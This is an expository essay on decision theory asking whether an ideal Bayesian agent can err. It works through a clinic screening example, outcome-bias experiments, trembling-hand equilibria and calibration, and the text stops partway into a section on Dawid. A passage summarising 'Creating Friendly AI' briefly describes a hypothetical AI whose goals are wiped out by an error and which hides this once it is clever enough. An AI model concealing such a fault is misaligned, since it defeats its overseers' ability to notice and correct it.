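# Can an ideal Bayesian agent make mistakes?

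## The ideal Bayesian agent and the claim that it makes no mistakes

An ideal Bayesian agent is a theoretical reasoner that assigns a probability to everything it considers, revises those probabilities by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives, and picks the act with the highest expected value. It has unlimited computing power. Economists and philosophers use it as a model of perfect rationality, and some also judge real people by it, who miscalculate, forget things and make slips such as signing the wrong form. The ideal agent does none of this, so it may never make mistakes, but that depends on what counts as a mistake and what "ideal" is taken to include.

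A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The agent's prior is its credence before it takes a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is its credence afterwards. The agent moves from prior to posterior by conditioning, which means that when it learns evidence E, its new credence in a hypothesis H is its previous credence in H given E. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by the result's probability.

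### A clinic with one test

Suppose 10% of the patients in a clinic have an illness. A test detects 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. The agent knows these figures and nothing else about the next patient, so its prior that the patient is ill is 0.1.

Now the test comes back positive. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive. The other 900 are healthy, and 90 of those test positive too. Half of the 180 positive results therefore come from ill patients, and the agent's posterior is 50%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the head-count:

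P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

Negative results come from 10 ill patients and 810 healthy ones, so the posterior probability of illness after a negative result is 10/820, or about 1.2%. After a positive result it is 50%, because the healthy outnumber the ill by nine to one and produce just as many positives. Many people expect 90% from a test that is right nine times in ten.

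To decide whom to treat, the agent also needs to know how bad each outcome is. Suppose the loss is 100 for an untreated illness, 10 for a treated illness, 20 for a needless treatment and 0 for leaving a healthy patient alone. Utility is the negative of loss, so maximising expected utility means minimising expected loss. If the agent's credence that the patient is ill is p, treating has an expected loss of 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p, and not treating has an expected loss of 100p. Treating has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 2/11, or about 18%. After a positive result, the expected loss is 15 with treatment and 50 without. After a negative result, it is about 19.9 with treatment and about 1.2 without. So the agent treats exactly those patients who test positive.

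The agent could also reach this policy by comparing whole rules in advance, instead of waiting for each result and then choosing. A rule assigns an act to each possible result, so with two results and two acts there are only four rules.

| Rule | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 10 |
| Treat everybody | 19 |
| Treat those who test positive | 3.7 |
| Treat those who test negative | 25.3 |

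The two methods agree, both in this example and in the general model of decision under uncertainty that *Cautiousness* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2012) lays out and then criticises. In that model, choosing the best act for each signal amounts to choosing the best rule from signals to acts. Someone who could see who was ill would treat those patients and nobody else, at an average cost of 1. The test does not give the agent enough information to do that, and no rule that relies on this test alone has an average cost below 3.7.

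### Belief, choice and law

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s that a person's degrees of belief show in the bets the person would accept. The statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory of belief and choice in 1954. He began with axioms about consistency in choosing between uncertain prospects and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if maximising expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. The theorem concerns the pattern of a person's choices, whether or not any calculation lies behind them. As Sugden (1991) points out in a survey of rational choice theory, Savage's theory also gives no advice on how to form a probability judgement. It defines such judgements through preferences over acts and requires them to be consistent with one another. Savage accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence could hold different degrees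 of belief.

A stricter view treats Bayes' theorem as a law of reasoning. In *Science Isn’t Strict Enough* (2008), a blog essay that credits the physicist E. T. Jaynes as one of its influences, Yudkowsky works through a screening case much like the clinic. Of the women screened, 1% have breast cancer, and the test catches 80% of the cancers but gives false alarms to 10% of the healthy women. A positive result then makes cancer 7.5% likely. The figure for the clinic was 50% with the same false alarm rate, and most of the difference comes from the lower prior here. Yudkowsky argues that a reasoner may not choose 7.4% or 7.6% instead, because "The laws of probability are laws." He extends this to cases where nobody supplies a prior, arguing that a reasoner who doesn't know the right starting probability has to guess it but still isn't free to pick any number they like.

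These two views disagree about whether a prior can be a mistake. Suppose two agents at the clinic have the same background evidence but different priors. On Savage's theory, neither is mistaken so long as each is consistent. On the stricter view, at least one has the wrong prior. The screening case cannot settle the matter, because it states all the frequencies and everyone who accepts them gets 7.5%. The dispute is about cases where the frequencies are not given. Sugden discusses a similar assumption in game theory, that valid reasoning leads from any body of information to a single set of rational beliefs, and calls it an act of faith as long as nobody has shown what that reasoning is. That seems fair, and an argument about the ideal agent should not assume there is one correct prior unless someone has said how to find it.

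### What the ideal agent has that people lack

The agent in the clinic got its answers easily because it relied on six idealisations in addition to the rule of maximising expected utility. An agent could satisfy some of these idealisations without the others.

1. Its credences are coherent, which is to say that they obey the axioms of probability. If it gives 10% to the patient's being ill, it gives 90% to the patient's not being ill.
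2. It has a prior to start from. This covers the error rates of the test as well as the share of patients who are ill.
3. It always conditions on what it learns, and never changes its credences in any other way.
4. It is logically omniscient: it is certain of every logical truth and aware of everything that its beliefs entail. The step from the clinic's figures to 50% costs it no effort, and neither would a step that took a mathematician ten years.
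5. It executes faultlessly. Its calculations come out right, and the act it performs is the act it chose.
6. It knows its own credences, exactly.

The usual defence of coherence appeals to a small set of theorems, which *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, a critical essay on an internet forum, lists and then attacks. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from general requirements on reasoning. Dutch book arguments show that an incoherent agent will accept a set of bets that it considers individually fair but that together guarantee it a loss. The complete class theorems say, roughly and under certain mathematical conditions, that any way of making decisions can be matched or beaten by a Bayesian one. The essay objects that these results leave out what one would most want from a reasoner, which is that it approaches the truth as data accumulate and that its stated probabilities match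 the frequencies (calibration). Coherence alone guarantees neither. An agent could be perfectly coherent and still come to the clinic convinced that one patient in a million was ill. Coherence is still useful for avoiding a guaranteed loss, but it is not enough to support the claim that the agent makes no mistakes.

Compte and Postlewaite object to the prior for a different reason. Economic models typically assume an agent who doesn't know the state of the world but knows precisely how states and signals are related. In the clinic, the agent doesn't know whether the patient is ill but knows exactly how often the test is wrong. If it is hard to know whether the patient is ill, it is presumably harder to know the test's error rates. Letting the agent be uncertain about the error rates too only moves the difficulty up a level, because the agent must then know the exact parameters of its probability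 distribution over them. Compte and Postlewaite also describe Tom, who has thought as hard as he can about a new problem and arrived at a probability that still feels like a guess. Tom realises that he might have reached the same number with far more information. His expected utilities would be the same in both cases, but he feels he should be more cautious when he has less information. The ideal agent would be equally cautious in both cases, and it is fair to ask whether it should be.

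Logical omniscience gets less discussion, perhaps because it is convenient. Sugden lists a strong form of it among the standard assumptions of game theory, namely that every theorem anyone could prove about the game is common knowledge, so that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. This is harmless enough for a small game. Van Damme (2002) remarks in passing in *Strategic Equilibrium* that playing the theoretically correct strategy in chess may be infeasible because nobody can compute it.

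Savage himself had doubts about the last item on the list. In a passage that Compte and Postlewaite quote, he observed that his postulates imply he can determine, to any degree of accuracy, his own probability that the next American president will be a Democrat, yet he could do so only roughly. No amount of information about the election would remove this difficulty, because it concerns Savage's knowledge of his own mind.

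### The argument

Given this description, there is a short argument that the agent makes no mistakes. The argument is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any particular author.

1. A mistake is a failure to do as well as one's information allowed.
2. The ideal Bayesian agent always does as well as its information allows.
3. Therefore, the ideal Bayesian agent makes no mistakes.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion must reject a premise or find an ambiguity in one.

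Premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent does as well as its information allows as judged by its own credences, or as measured by what actually happens in the clinic. Compte and Postlewaite distinguish two perspectives in economics that correspond to these readings. In the subjective perspective, the agent takes its beliefs at face value, however it came by them, and maximises accordingly. Premise 2 is then close to true by definition, but it is a weak claim, because an agent with absurd beliefs could satisfy it while harming most of its patients. In the omniscient perspective, the agent understands how its data bear on its problem, and its posteriors are correct. Premise 2 is then a strong claim, which in the clinic means an average cost of 3.7, but it holds only because the model gives the agent a correct prior.

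Several questions therefore bear on premise 2. Do the things to which the agent gives 70% come true about 70% of the time? What happens to an agent whose prior is badly off or excludes the true hypothesis? Should the agent ever doubt its own reasoning? How much of the premise still holds when computation is limited, so that checking its work becomes worthwhile and what the agent states can differ from what it assumes when it acts? The answer to each question removes or weakens at least one item on the list above.

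Game theorists have already tried dropping the assumption of faultless execution. The economist Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975) did so to solve a problem about threats. Van Damme explains the problem with a game in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market that a chain store holds. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 3. If it enters, the chain can either acquiesce, which gives the newcomer 3 and the chain 1, or fight, which gives both of them 0. Suppose the newcomer plans to stay out and the chain plans to fight any entry. Neither can gain by changing its own plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. Yet the chain's plan is irrational, because if the newcomer did enter, the chain would get 0 by fighting and 1 by acquiescing. The plan doesn't lower the chain's payoff only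 because the newcomer stays out.

Selten's remedy was to assume that players occasionally make mistakes. At every decision point the player suffers, with some small probability, what he called "momentary insanity", and an unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the act, giving every available act some chance. If the newcomer means to stay out but enters by mistake once in a thousand times, a plan to fight lowers the chain's average payoff by about 0.001 compared with a plan to acquiesce, which is enough to rule out the plan to fight. Selten then let the probability of a mistake shrink towards zero and kept only those equilibria that are limits of equilibria in the games with mistakes. In van Damme's account, this treats complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality. On this view, a completely rational player makes no mistakes because the chance of one has shrunk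 to zero, but we still have to consider mistakes to work out what such a player would plan.

Whenever Selten's players move, they choose the best plan available, allowing for slips, and their mistakes occur only in carrying it out. In the clinic, if an agent did the opposite of what it had chosen once in a hundred times, its average cost would rise from 3.7 to about 3.9, even though its credences and calculations were perfect. So premise 2 requires faultless execution as well as faultless thought. A later paper, *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, grants that trembles by otherwise perfectly rational players are logically consistent but questions whether they are empirically plausible. That objection concerns the use of trembles to describe people and does not affect the point about premise 2.

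Premise 1 defines a mistake as doing worse than one's information allowed, which raises almost no problems for the ideal agent. Doing worse in this sense is the sort of choice one would take back after going over the same information again. The definition is harder to accept for an agent with ten seconds to decide. A chess position and the rules together contain all the information needed to find a best move, so by premise 1 every move that falls short of perfect play is a mistake, including moves that no human could have improved on. Either limited agents make mistakes almost constantly, or the definition needs to take account of what they could have worked out.

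Premise 1 may also count too few things as mistakes. For every 1,000 patients, the agent in the clinic treats 90 healthy people and sends 10 ill people home. It will keep its policy even after learning about all 100 cases, because it expected these results from the policy. By premise 1, none of the 100 is a mistake, though the 10 ill people who were sent home may well call their own cases mistakes.

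## Mistakes, bad luck and false beliefs

Suppose the clinic sends an ill patient home. A relative calls that a mistake, and the ideal agent stands by its policy. The two may agree on all the facts but mean different things by "mistake", which has at least seven meanings that matter here.

### Seven things people call mistakes

1. A false belief. A patient tests negative, the agent becomes 98.8% confident that she is healthy, and she is in fact ill.
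2. A bad outcome, meaning a result worse than another available act would have brought. An ill patient tests positive, the agent treats him, and a rare reaction to the drug harms him more than the illness would have done.
3. A choice worse than an all-knowing agent's. The agent treats a healthy patient who has tested positive. Anyone who could see that he was healthy would have left him alone.
4. A choice worse than one's information allowed. A doctor who has all the clinic's figures treats everybody, at an average cost of 19. She could have worked out from the same figures that treating only those who test positive costs 3.7.
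5. A miscalculation. A doctor works out the probability of illness after a positive result and gets 90% instead of 50%.
6. A slip in carrying out a decision. A doctor decides to send a patient home and then ticks the box for treatment.
7. The pursuit of a goal that someone else calls wrong. A critic puts the loss from a needless treatment at 200, where the clinic puts it at 20. On the critic's figures, treating a patient who tests positive has an expected loss of 105 and sending him home has one of 50, so the clinic should never treat anyone on the strength of this test.

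Mistakes, bad luck and false beliefs often occur together, but any of them can occur without some of the others. When the agent treats a healthy patient who tested positive, it has no false belief about him, because its credence that he was ill was only 50%. The doctor who gets 90% treats her patient, as the ideal agent would, so her miscalculation doesn't change what she does. Another doctor might get every figure right and still treat a patient with a negative result because he insisted, even though her information supported a better choice.

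The hardest distinction to draw is between a bad outcome and a choice worse than an all-knowing agent's. If an all-knowing agent foresees everything, including the drug reaction, the two always coincide. They differ if the reaction is still a matter of chance when the agent gives the drug. Someone who knew that the patient was ill, and knew the odds of a reaction, would also have treated him, so the choice was no worse than an all-knowing agent's even though the outcome was bad.

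By definition, an ideal Bayesian agent never miscalculates, never slips and never chooses worse than its information allows, provided that what the information allows is judged by the agent's own credences. It can still have false beliefs, suffer bad outcomes and make choices that an all-knowing agent would have avoided, because it may lack the relevant facts. Critics can also object to its goals, since the definition doesn't specify which goals an ideal agent should have.

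### Fewest errors and lowest cost

Suppose an act is an error whenever someone who knew which patients were ill would have acted differently. Then the ideal agent errs with 10% of its patients, and so does a clinic that treats nobody.

| Rule | Treated needlessly | Ill and untreated | Error rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those who test positive | 9% | 1% | 10% | 3.7 |
| Treat nobody | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
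| Treat everybody | 90% | 0% | 90% | 19 |

The first two rules produce the same number of errors, but of different kinds. Out of 1,000 patients, the ideal agent treats 90 needlessly, for a total loss of 1,800, and leaves 10 ill patients untreated, for a loss of 1,000. The 90 ill patients it rightly treats add 900, for a total of 3,700. A clinic that treats nobody makes 100 errors, each with a loss of 100.

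No rule that relies on this test alone has an error rate below 10%. An agent makes the fewest errors by assuming whichever state is more probable given the test result. After a negative result, the agent assumes that the patient is healthy, which is wrong for 1% of all patients. After a positive result, the two states are equally probable, and either assumption is wrong for 9% of all patients. Statisticians call the total of 10% the Bayes error rate, the lowest that the available information permits. Even an agent with unlimited computing power cannot get below it without a better test.

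The first two rules tie only because the numbers are round. If the test wrongly flagged 12% of healthy patients instead of 10%, 90 ill patients and 108 healthy ones would test positive. Treating nobody would still be wrong for 10% of patients, but treating those who test positive would now be wrong for 11.8%. The average loss would be 10 for treating nobody and about 4.1 for treating those who test positive. An ideal agent with the clinic's losses would therefore choose the rule with more errors, while anyone who judged the rules by counting errors would prefer to leave every ill patient untreated.

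Error management theory, which evolutionary psychologists use to explain some human biases, starts from the same point. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) illustrates it with a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from grain. A winnower can blow away wheat or fail to blow away chaff. If lost wheat costs more, the operator should turn the blower down and accept more chaff, even though a higher speed would reduce total errors. According to the theory, evolution has tuned human judgement in a similar way, so that people often make the less harmful error and rarely make the more harmful one.

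McKay and Efferson's model shows that even a modest difference in the costs of two errors has a large effect on the belief needed for action. Let z be the cost of the more expensive error divided by the cost of the cheaper one. For someone whose choices contain no random noise, the model implies guarding against the expensive error whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + z). In the clinic, failing to treat an ill patient costs 90 more than treating him, and treating a healthy patient costs 20 more than leaving him alone. So z is 4.5 and the threshold is 2/11, the same 18% as before. The threshold is 50% when the two errors cost the same, 33% when one costs twice as much as the other, and about 9% when it costs ten times as much.

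So far this is ordinary expected utility theory. McKay and Efferson imagine a film star who approaches women in bars and minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap that a 1% chance of success is enough for him. If 2% of women are receptive and he knows it, he will approach all of them and get slapped 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are not distorted. Error management theory adds the claim that distorted beliefs can be useful, because they lead people to avoid serious errors. McKay and Efferson point out that this requires some constraint on people's capacity to form Bayesian beliefs.

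The doctor who takes a positive result to mean a 90% chance of illness treats exactly the same patients as the ideal agent, at the same cost of 3.7, so her decisions don't reveal her miscalculation. Her distorted belief does no harm here, but no distortion could bring the cost below 3.7, so an agent that already calculates perfectly would not benefit from one.

### Choosing an act one knows is not the best

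At the clinic, the agent never knows which of its acts are errors, but Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) describes a case in which the agent does know. Jill, a physician, is choosing among three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure John completely and one will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

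Jill should surely give the drug that brings relief. If a cure has a loss of 0, relief a loss of 10 and death a loss of 1,000, the safe drug has an expected loss of 10 and each of the others has one of 500. Yet Jill knows that one of the other two drugs would be better for John, so she knows in advance that an all-knowing agent would choose differently. To make as few errors as possible, she would have to pick one of the risky drugs, since each has a 50% chance of being the best choice and the safe drug has no chance. Doing that with many patients like John would kill about half of them.

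Philosophers disagree about whether Jill *ought* to give the safe drug. For an objectivist, what a person ought to do depends on the facts, including facts she has no way of knowing. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives a standard statement of one such view, that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences, including long-term ones. On this view, Jill ought to give John whichever drug would cure him. The main rival view, which Mason calls prospectivism in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, is that what Jill ought to do depends on her prospects given what she has to go on, so she ought to give the safe drug.

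Jackson's case is the best argument for prospectivism. Someone who asks what she ought to do wants an answer she can act on, and Jill can't act on "give the drug that cures". Objectivists can reply that Jill does wrong but is blameless. That reply works well for someone who doesn't realise she is acting wrongly, but it implies that Jill does wrong knowingly and *because* she is conscientious, which is much harder to accept.

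Objectivists also have a good argument from advice. Suppose a pharmacologist knows which drug cures, and Jill asks her what she ought to do. The natural answer is "give him this one", which seems to tell Jill what she already ought to do. If what Jill ought to do depended on her evidence, the safe drug would have been the right one to give when she asked, and the pharmacologist would have changed what Jill ought to do instead of telling her. Prospectivists can accept this and say that a careful person seeks advice because a decision based on better evidence is likely to turn out better. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't explain why Jill's question feels like a request for information.

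On one compromise, we ought to do what is actually best but ought to *try* to do what is best in expectation. Other philosophers say that "ought" has two senses and that the dispute is largely verbal. Two senses are enough for judging the ideal agent. Jill's choice is wrong given the facts but right given her evidence. She would not take it back without learning something new, so it is not the kind of mistake she could find by reviewing the same information.

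What a person's evidence supports can also differ from what she believes. Mason notes that H. A. Prichard convinced the philosopher W. D. Ross to adopt a subjective view of obligation. Zimmerman discusses this change of mind using the example of a borrower who has promised to return a book by Friday, and rejects both Ross's earlier objective view and his later subjective one. An agent at the clinic that began with an extremely low prior for illness would send everyone home and be right by its own beliefs. Whether it was also right by its evidence depends on whether the evidence ruled out that prior.

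### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this with five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They accepted that a result can sometimes be good evidence of a decision's quality. If we don't know what a surgeon knew, a patient's death is some reason to suspect that the surgeon ignored a risk. A result can also teach the decision maker about the odds for next time. So Baron and Hershey told their subjects everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, and checked whether the result still affected how the subjects judged the decision.

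In the first experiment, 20 students each rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. In different versions, either the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or killed him. Each student saw all the versions, spread through the questionnaire, and the instructions reminded them to rate the quality of the thinking.

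Across all the matched cases, successes scored an average of 0.70 higher than failures. Subjects rated the success higher in 44% of the pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and both equally in the rest, partly because many subjects remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether the result ought to count. Seven said no, though those seven had rated successes higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but the ratings of all four showed the bias.

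In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating.

| Mean rating of the decision to operate | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
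| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect was larger in the replication, though the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. Unlike in the original experiment, participants mostly said that one *should* take the result into account, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 of them said that one should not, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). So only a small minority of the later sample violated a standard they accepted, as people did in the original experiment. Many of the others may have been using "correct" in a sense that includes the outcome.

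A subject might also suspect that a physician knew more than the questionnaire mentioned. Baron and Hershey reduced this worry in their third experiment by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated his decision to take the $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

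In the last experiment, the worse decision had the better outcome. Members of a class on decision-making read about another student who drew a card first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary deck, winning $20 for each red card. A red first card made the unknown deck more attractive, so the student should have stayed with it. After a black first card, switching was sensible. The student switched in both versions of the story, so the decision was better in the version where the student lost. Of the 29 readers of the winning version, 13 became more willing to let the student make choices for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 readers of the losing version, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

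If the patients' relatives think like these subjects, they will judge the ideal agent more harshly for sending home the 10 ill patients than for sending home the 810 healthy ones, although it made the same decision on the same evidence in all 820 cases. Their complaint may be useful, since it could prompt someone to check the test's error rates. But once those rates are known for certain, the complaint is no reason to change the policy.

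### Slips, short-sighted plans and confused goals

Psychologists who study human error use "mistake" more narrowly. In a distinction associated with Donald Norman and James Reason, a slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, such as ticking the wrong box on a form. A mistake is a faulty intention or plan, such as treating everybody because one has misread the figures, and the person may carry it out perfectly. The two need different remedies, since a clearer form would help prevent the wrong tick but not the decision to treat everybody.

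*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divides mistakes more finely, in a computer model of how people infer someone else's goal. The person being observed can go wrong in three ways. At each step, there is a small probability that she confuses her goal with a similar one, as when she misspells a word she means to write. She plans only a limited, randomly drawn number of steps ahead, and plans again when they run out. There is also a separate small probability that she performs an action other than the one she planned. The observer sees only her actions and uses Bayes' theorem to infer her original goal.

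The first experiment used a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors that each use up a key. In one animation the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It spends its only key on the first door without first collecting the two other keys, and gets stuck at the second. The 18 people in the analysis recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see it would never get there. The model inferred the same goal. A rival model assumed that the agent had worked out the value of every position in the maze and went wrong only through random noise in its actions. It shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach.

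The rival model resembles Selten's player, who plans perfectly but acts with a trembling hand. It slightly outperformed the fuller model when the agent took a few false steps and corrected itself. It fails when the plan is at fault, because an agent that had looked far enough ahead would never have used up the key. Across all 16 animations, the fuller model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average human judgement. The sample was small, and Alanqary and colleagues designed the animations to contain the kinds of mistake in their model, so the result doesn't show how common each kind is in ordinary life. It suggests that people attribute some failures to short-sighted planning and not only to clumsiness.

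A second experiment, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, included confused goals. The agent builds "paer", notices the error, and rebuilds it as "pear". The agent fails by its own standard, whereas the critic who objected to the clinic's losses applied a standard that the clinic does not share. The ideal agent never confuses its goals, but it may still have goals that others object to.

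### Would the agent take it back?

One way to separate mistakes from bad luck is to ask the person who decided. Gilboa, in *Questions in Decision Theory*, uses a test that he and David Schmeidler proposed in 2001. Under this test, a mode of behaviour is rational for a decision maker if she does not wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. The analysis may not include new facts, so regretting a losing lottery ticket once the numbers are out doesn't show that buying it was irrational. Gilboa treats rationality as subjective, relative to the decision maker.

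The test gives sensible results in the clinic example. A doctor who treats everybody will probably want to stop when she sees the head-count of 1,000 patients, so by this test her policy was irrational. The ideal agent passes because it is already aware of everything its beliefs entail, and so has already taken into account anything an analysis of its behaviour could contain.

Suppose a trainee also treats everybody but cannot follow the analysis. He hears the head-count, understands none of it and sees no reason to change. By the test, his policy is rational, although it is the same as the doctor's and does his patients exactly as much harm. If he took a statistics course and came to understand the analysis, the same behaviour would become irrational. Someone who regards rationality as subjective can accept this, since it is pointless to call a person irrational for ignoring an argument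 he cannot follow. But this makes it harder to say that the trainee was making a mistake before he took the course.

An obvious fix is to ask what the trainee *would* want if he could follow the analysis. We then have to say how much ability we are assuming he has. If we assume enough to follow this head-count, his policy fails the test, as it should. If we assume enough to follow any analysis at all, we are asking what the ideal agent would do in his place, and every imperfect chess move becomes a mistake again. We could instead count only analyses he could follow with reasonable effort, but then whether something is a mistake depends on how good his teacher is.

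The test also works only if the analysis is correct. Suppose a consultant tells a second trainee, who treats only those who test positive, that treating nobody has the same error rate and saves a lot of trouble. Both claims are true. But if the trainee doesn't realize that the errors differ in cost, he may well take back his choice of policy, which was not a mistake, and raise the average cost from 3.7 to 10.

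Weiss and Weiss (2012), in *Irrational*, observe that people who call someone else's decision irrational usually mean only that they find it foolish. The label can also be unfair, because the speaker may have the other person's goals wrong. Weiss and Weiss propose calling an everyday decision irrational if it is inconsistent with a policy that the decision maker has already set. This rival definition requires no analysis, so it works even for a trainee who follows no mathematics. If his policy is to treat those who test positive and he sends one of them home untreated, he can see that he has broken it. However, the definition does not rule out a policy of treating everybody, provided that he sticks to it.

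### Failing at one's own goals

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length proposal for designing AI systems that benefit people, distinguishes mistakes from wrong goals in machines. It defines a "non-malicious mistake" as a system's straightforward failure to achieve its own highest-level goals. The term excludes failures in which the goals have changed or the system has misunderstood them. The causes Yudkowsky lists include looking too few steps ahead, not understanding enough to predict side effects, and simple factual errors. For example, a system that does not want to hurt anyone makes such a mistake if it drops a refrigerator out of a third-floor window without checking the pavement.

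Because the definition includes factual errors as well as miscalculations, an ideal Bayesian agent could make non-malicious mistakes too. If the clinic gave the agent a wrong figure for the test's accuracy, the agent could choose perfectly by its own credences and still fail to achieve the low costs it wanted. An observer who knew the true figure would call this a mistake, and the agent would agree as soon as it learned the figure. Until then, it would not agree, however long it reviewed the information it had.

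Yudkowsky regards mistakes of this kind as among the least frightening an AI system could make. The system has a reason to trace and repair the cause, so each mistake makes the next less likely, and greater intelligence should make them rarer. He expects observers to see a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damages the system's concern for people. These were predictions about a design that nobody had built, and they assume the system can find and correct its own faults. He also describes a nightmare case, in which an innocent error wipes out the system's goals and nobody notices until the system is clever enough to hide it.

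The same problem arises on a small scale in the clinic. Suppose a typing error changes only the loss for an untreated illness, from 100 to 1. Treating someone who is certainly ill then has a loss of 10, and sending him home has a loss of 1, so the ideal agent will treat nobody. Its credences are as good as before, its calculations are correct, and it would find no reason to change by analysing its behaviour. The person who made the typing error would want to correct it, since the average loss by the original figures has risen from 3.7 to 10, but the agent no longer uses those figures.

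## Calibration and what it guarantees

After the typing error the agent treats nobody, yet its credences about its patients are as good as they were before. A common standard for good credences is calibration, the requirement that stated probabilities match frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability q that she uses,

P(the event happens | the forecast is q) = q

The agent in the clinic meets this standard. Of 1,000 patients, 180 test positive. The agent gives each of them a 50% chance of being ill, and 90 of them are. It gives each of the other 820 about a 1.2% chance, and 10 of them are ill.

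### Calibrated but useless

A forecaster who ignores the test and gives every patient a 10% chance of being ill is also perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the patients are ill. But her forecast cannot help anyone choose whom to treat. Since 10% is below the clinic's treatment threshold of 18%, a doctor who relies on it will treat nobody, with an average loss of 10 instead of 3.7.

The Brier score does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. The constant forecast scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. The test-based forecast scores 0.25 on the 18% of patients who test positive and about 0.012 on the rest, for an average of about 0.055.

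Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, divide the Brier score into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of the event among cases given that forecast. The refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among cases with the same forecast. The table adds the doctor from the previous section who takes a positive result to mean a 90% chance of illness, assuming that she gets the probability right after a negative result.

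| Forecast of illness | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 10 |
| 50% after a positive, 1.2% after a negative | 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 3.7 |
| 90% after a positive, 1.2% after a negative | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.084 | 3.7 |

The test lowers the refinement score by about 0.035, a gain that statisticians call resolution. It sorts the patients into groups with very different rates of illness, and the doctor benefits from that sorting even though her 90% estimate is wrong. She is the only miscalibrated forecaster in the table, but she treats the same patients as the ideal agent does.

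Foster and Hart give an even starker example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

### Errors the agent cannot foresee

Before a patient takes the test, the agent's credence that she is ill is 0.1. It expects a positive result with probability 0.18, which would raise the credence to 0.5, and a negative result with probability 0.82, which would lower it to 0.0122. Its expected posterior is therefore

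0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.0122 = 0.1

which is its prior. The same holds for any evidence that an ideal agent might receive. If it expected the test to raise its credence on average, its present credence would already be too low by its own lights.

The agent therefore expects its errors to average out to zero, which is the only sense in which it cannot foresee their direction. It knows that its credence will probably fall, but a fall would be only 8.8 percentage points and a rise would be 40, so the two cancel when weighted by their probabilities. It can also foresee the size of its errors, since it expects a mean squared error of 0.055 after the test.

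Someone who knows more than the agent may be able to predict its errors. Suppose a laboratory technician knows that today's batch of tests flags 30% of healthy patients instead of 10%. Out of 1,000 patients, 90 ill and 270 healthy ones will now test positive, so only 25% of those who test positive will be ill. The agent, unaware of the change, will still give each of them a 50% chance of being ill, and the technician can predict that this is too high.

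Yudkowsky calls an agent "efficient" relative to an observer if that observer cannot predict its errors. The agent in the clinic is efficient relative to someone who knows only the clinic's figures, but not relative to the technician. An agent can also be efficient merely because the observer knows little. A trainee who can't follow the head-count can't tell that the doctor's 90% is too high, so the doctor is efficient relative to the trainee even though she has miscalculated.

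### An agent certain of its own calibration

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asks what a coherent forecaster should expect of a long series of her forecasts. Each evening she learns whether it rained that day, then states the probability of rain for the next day. Someone checks her record on a selection of days. The selection can depend on anything known the evening before each day, including her forecast, but not on that day's weather.

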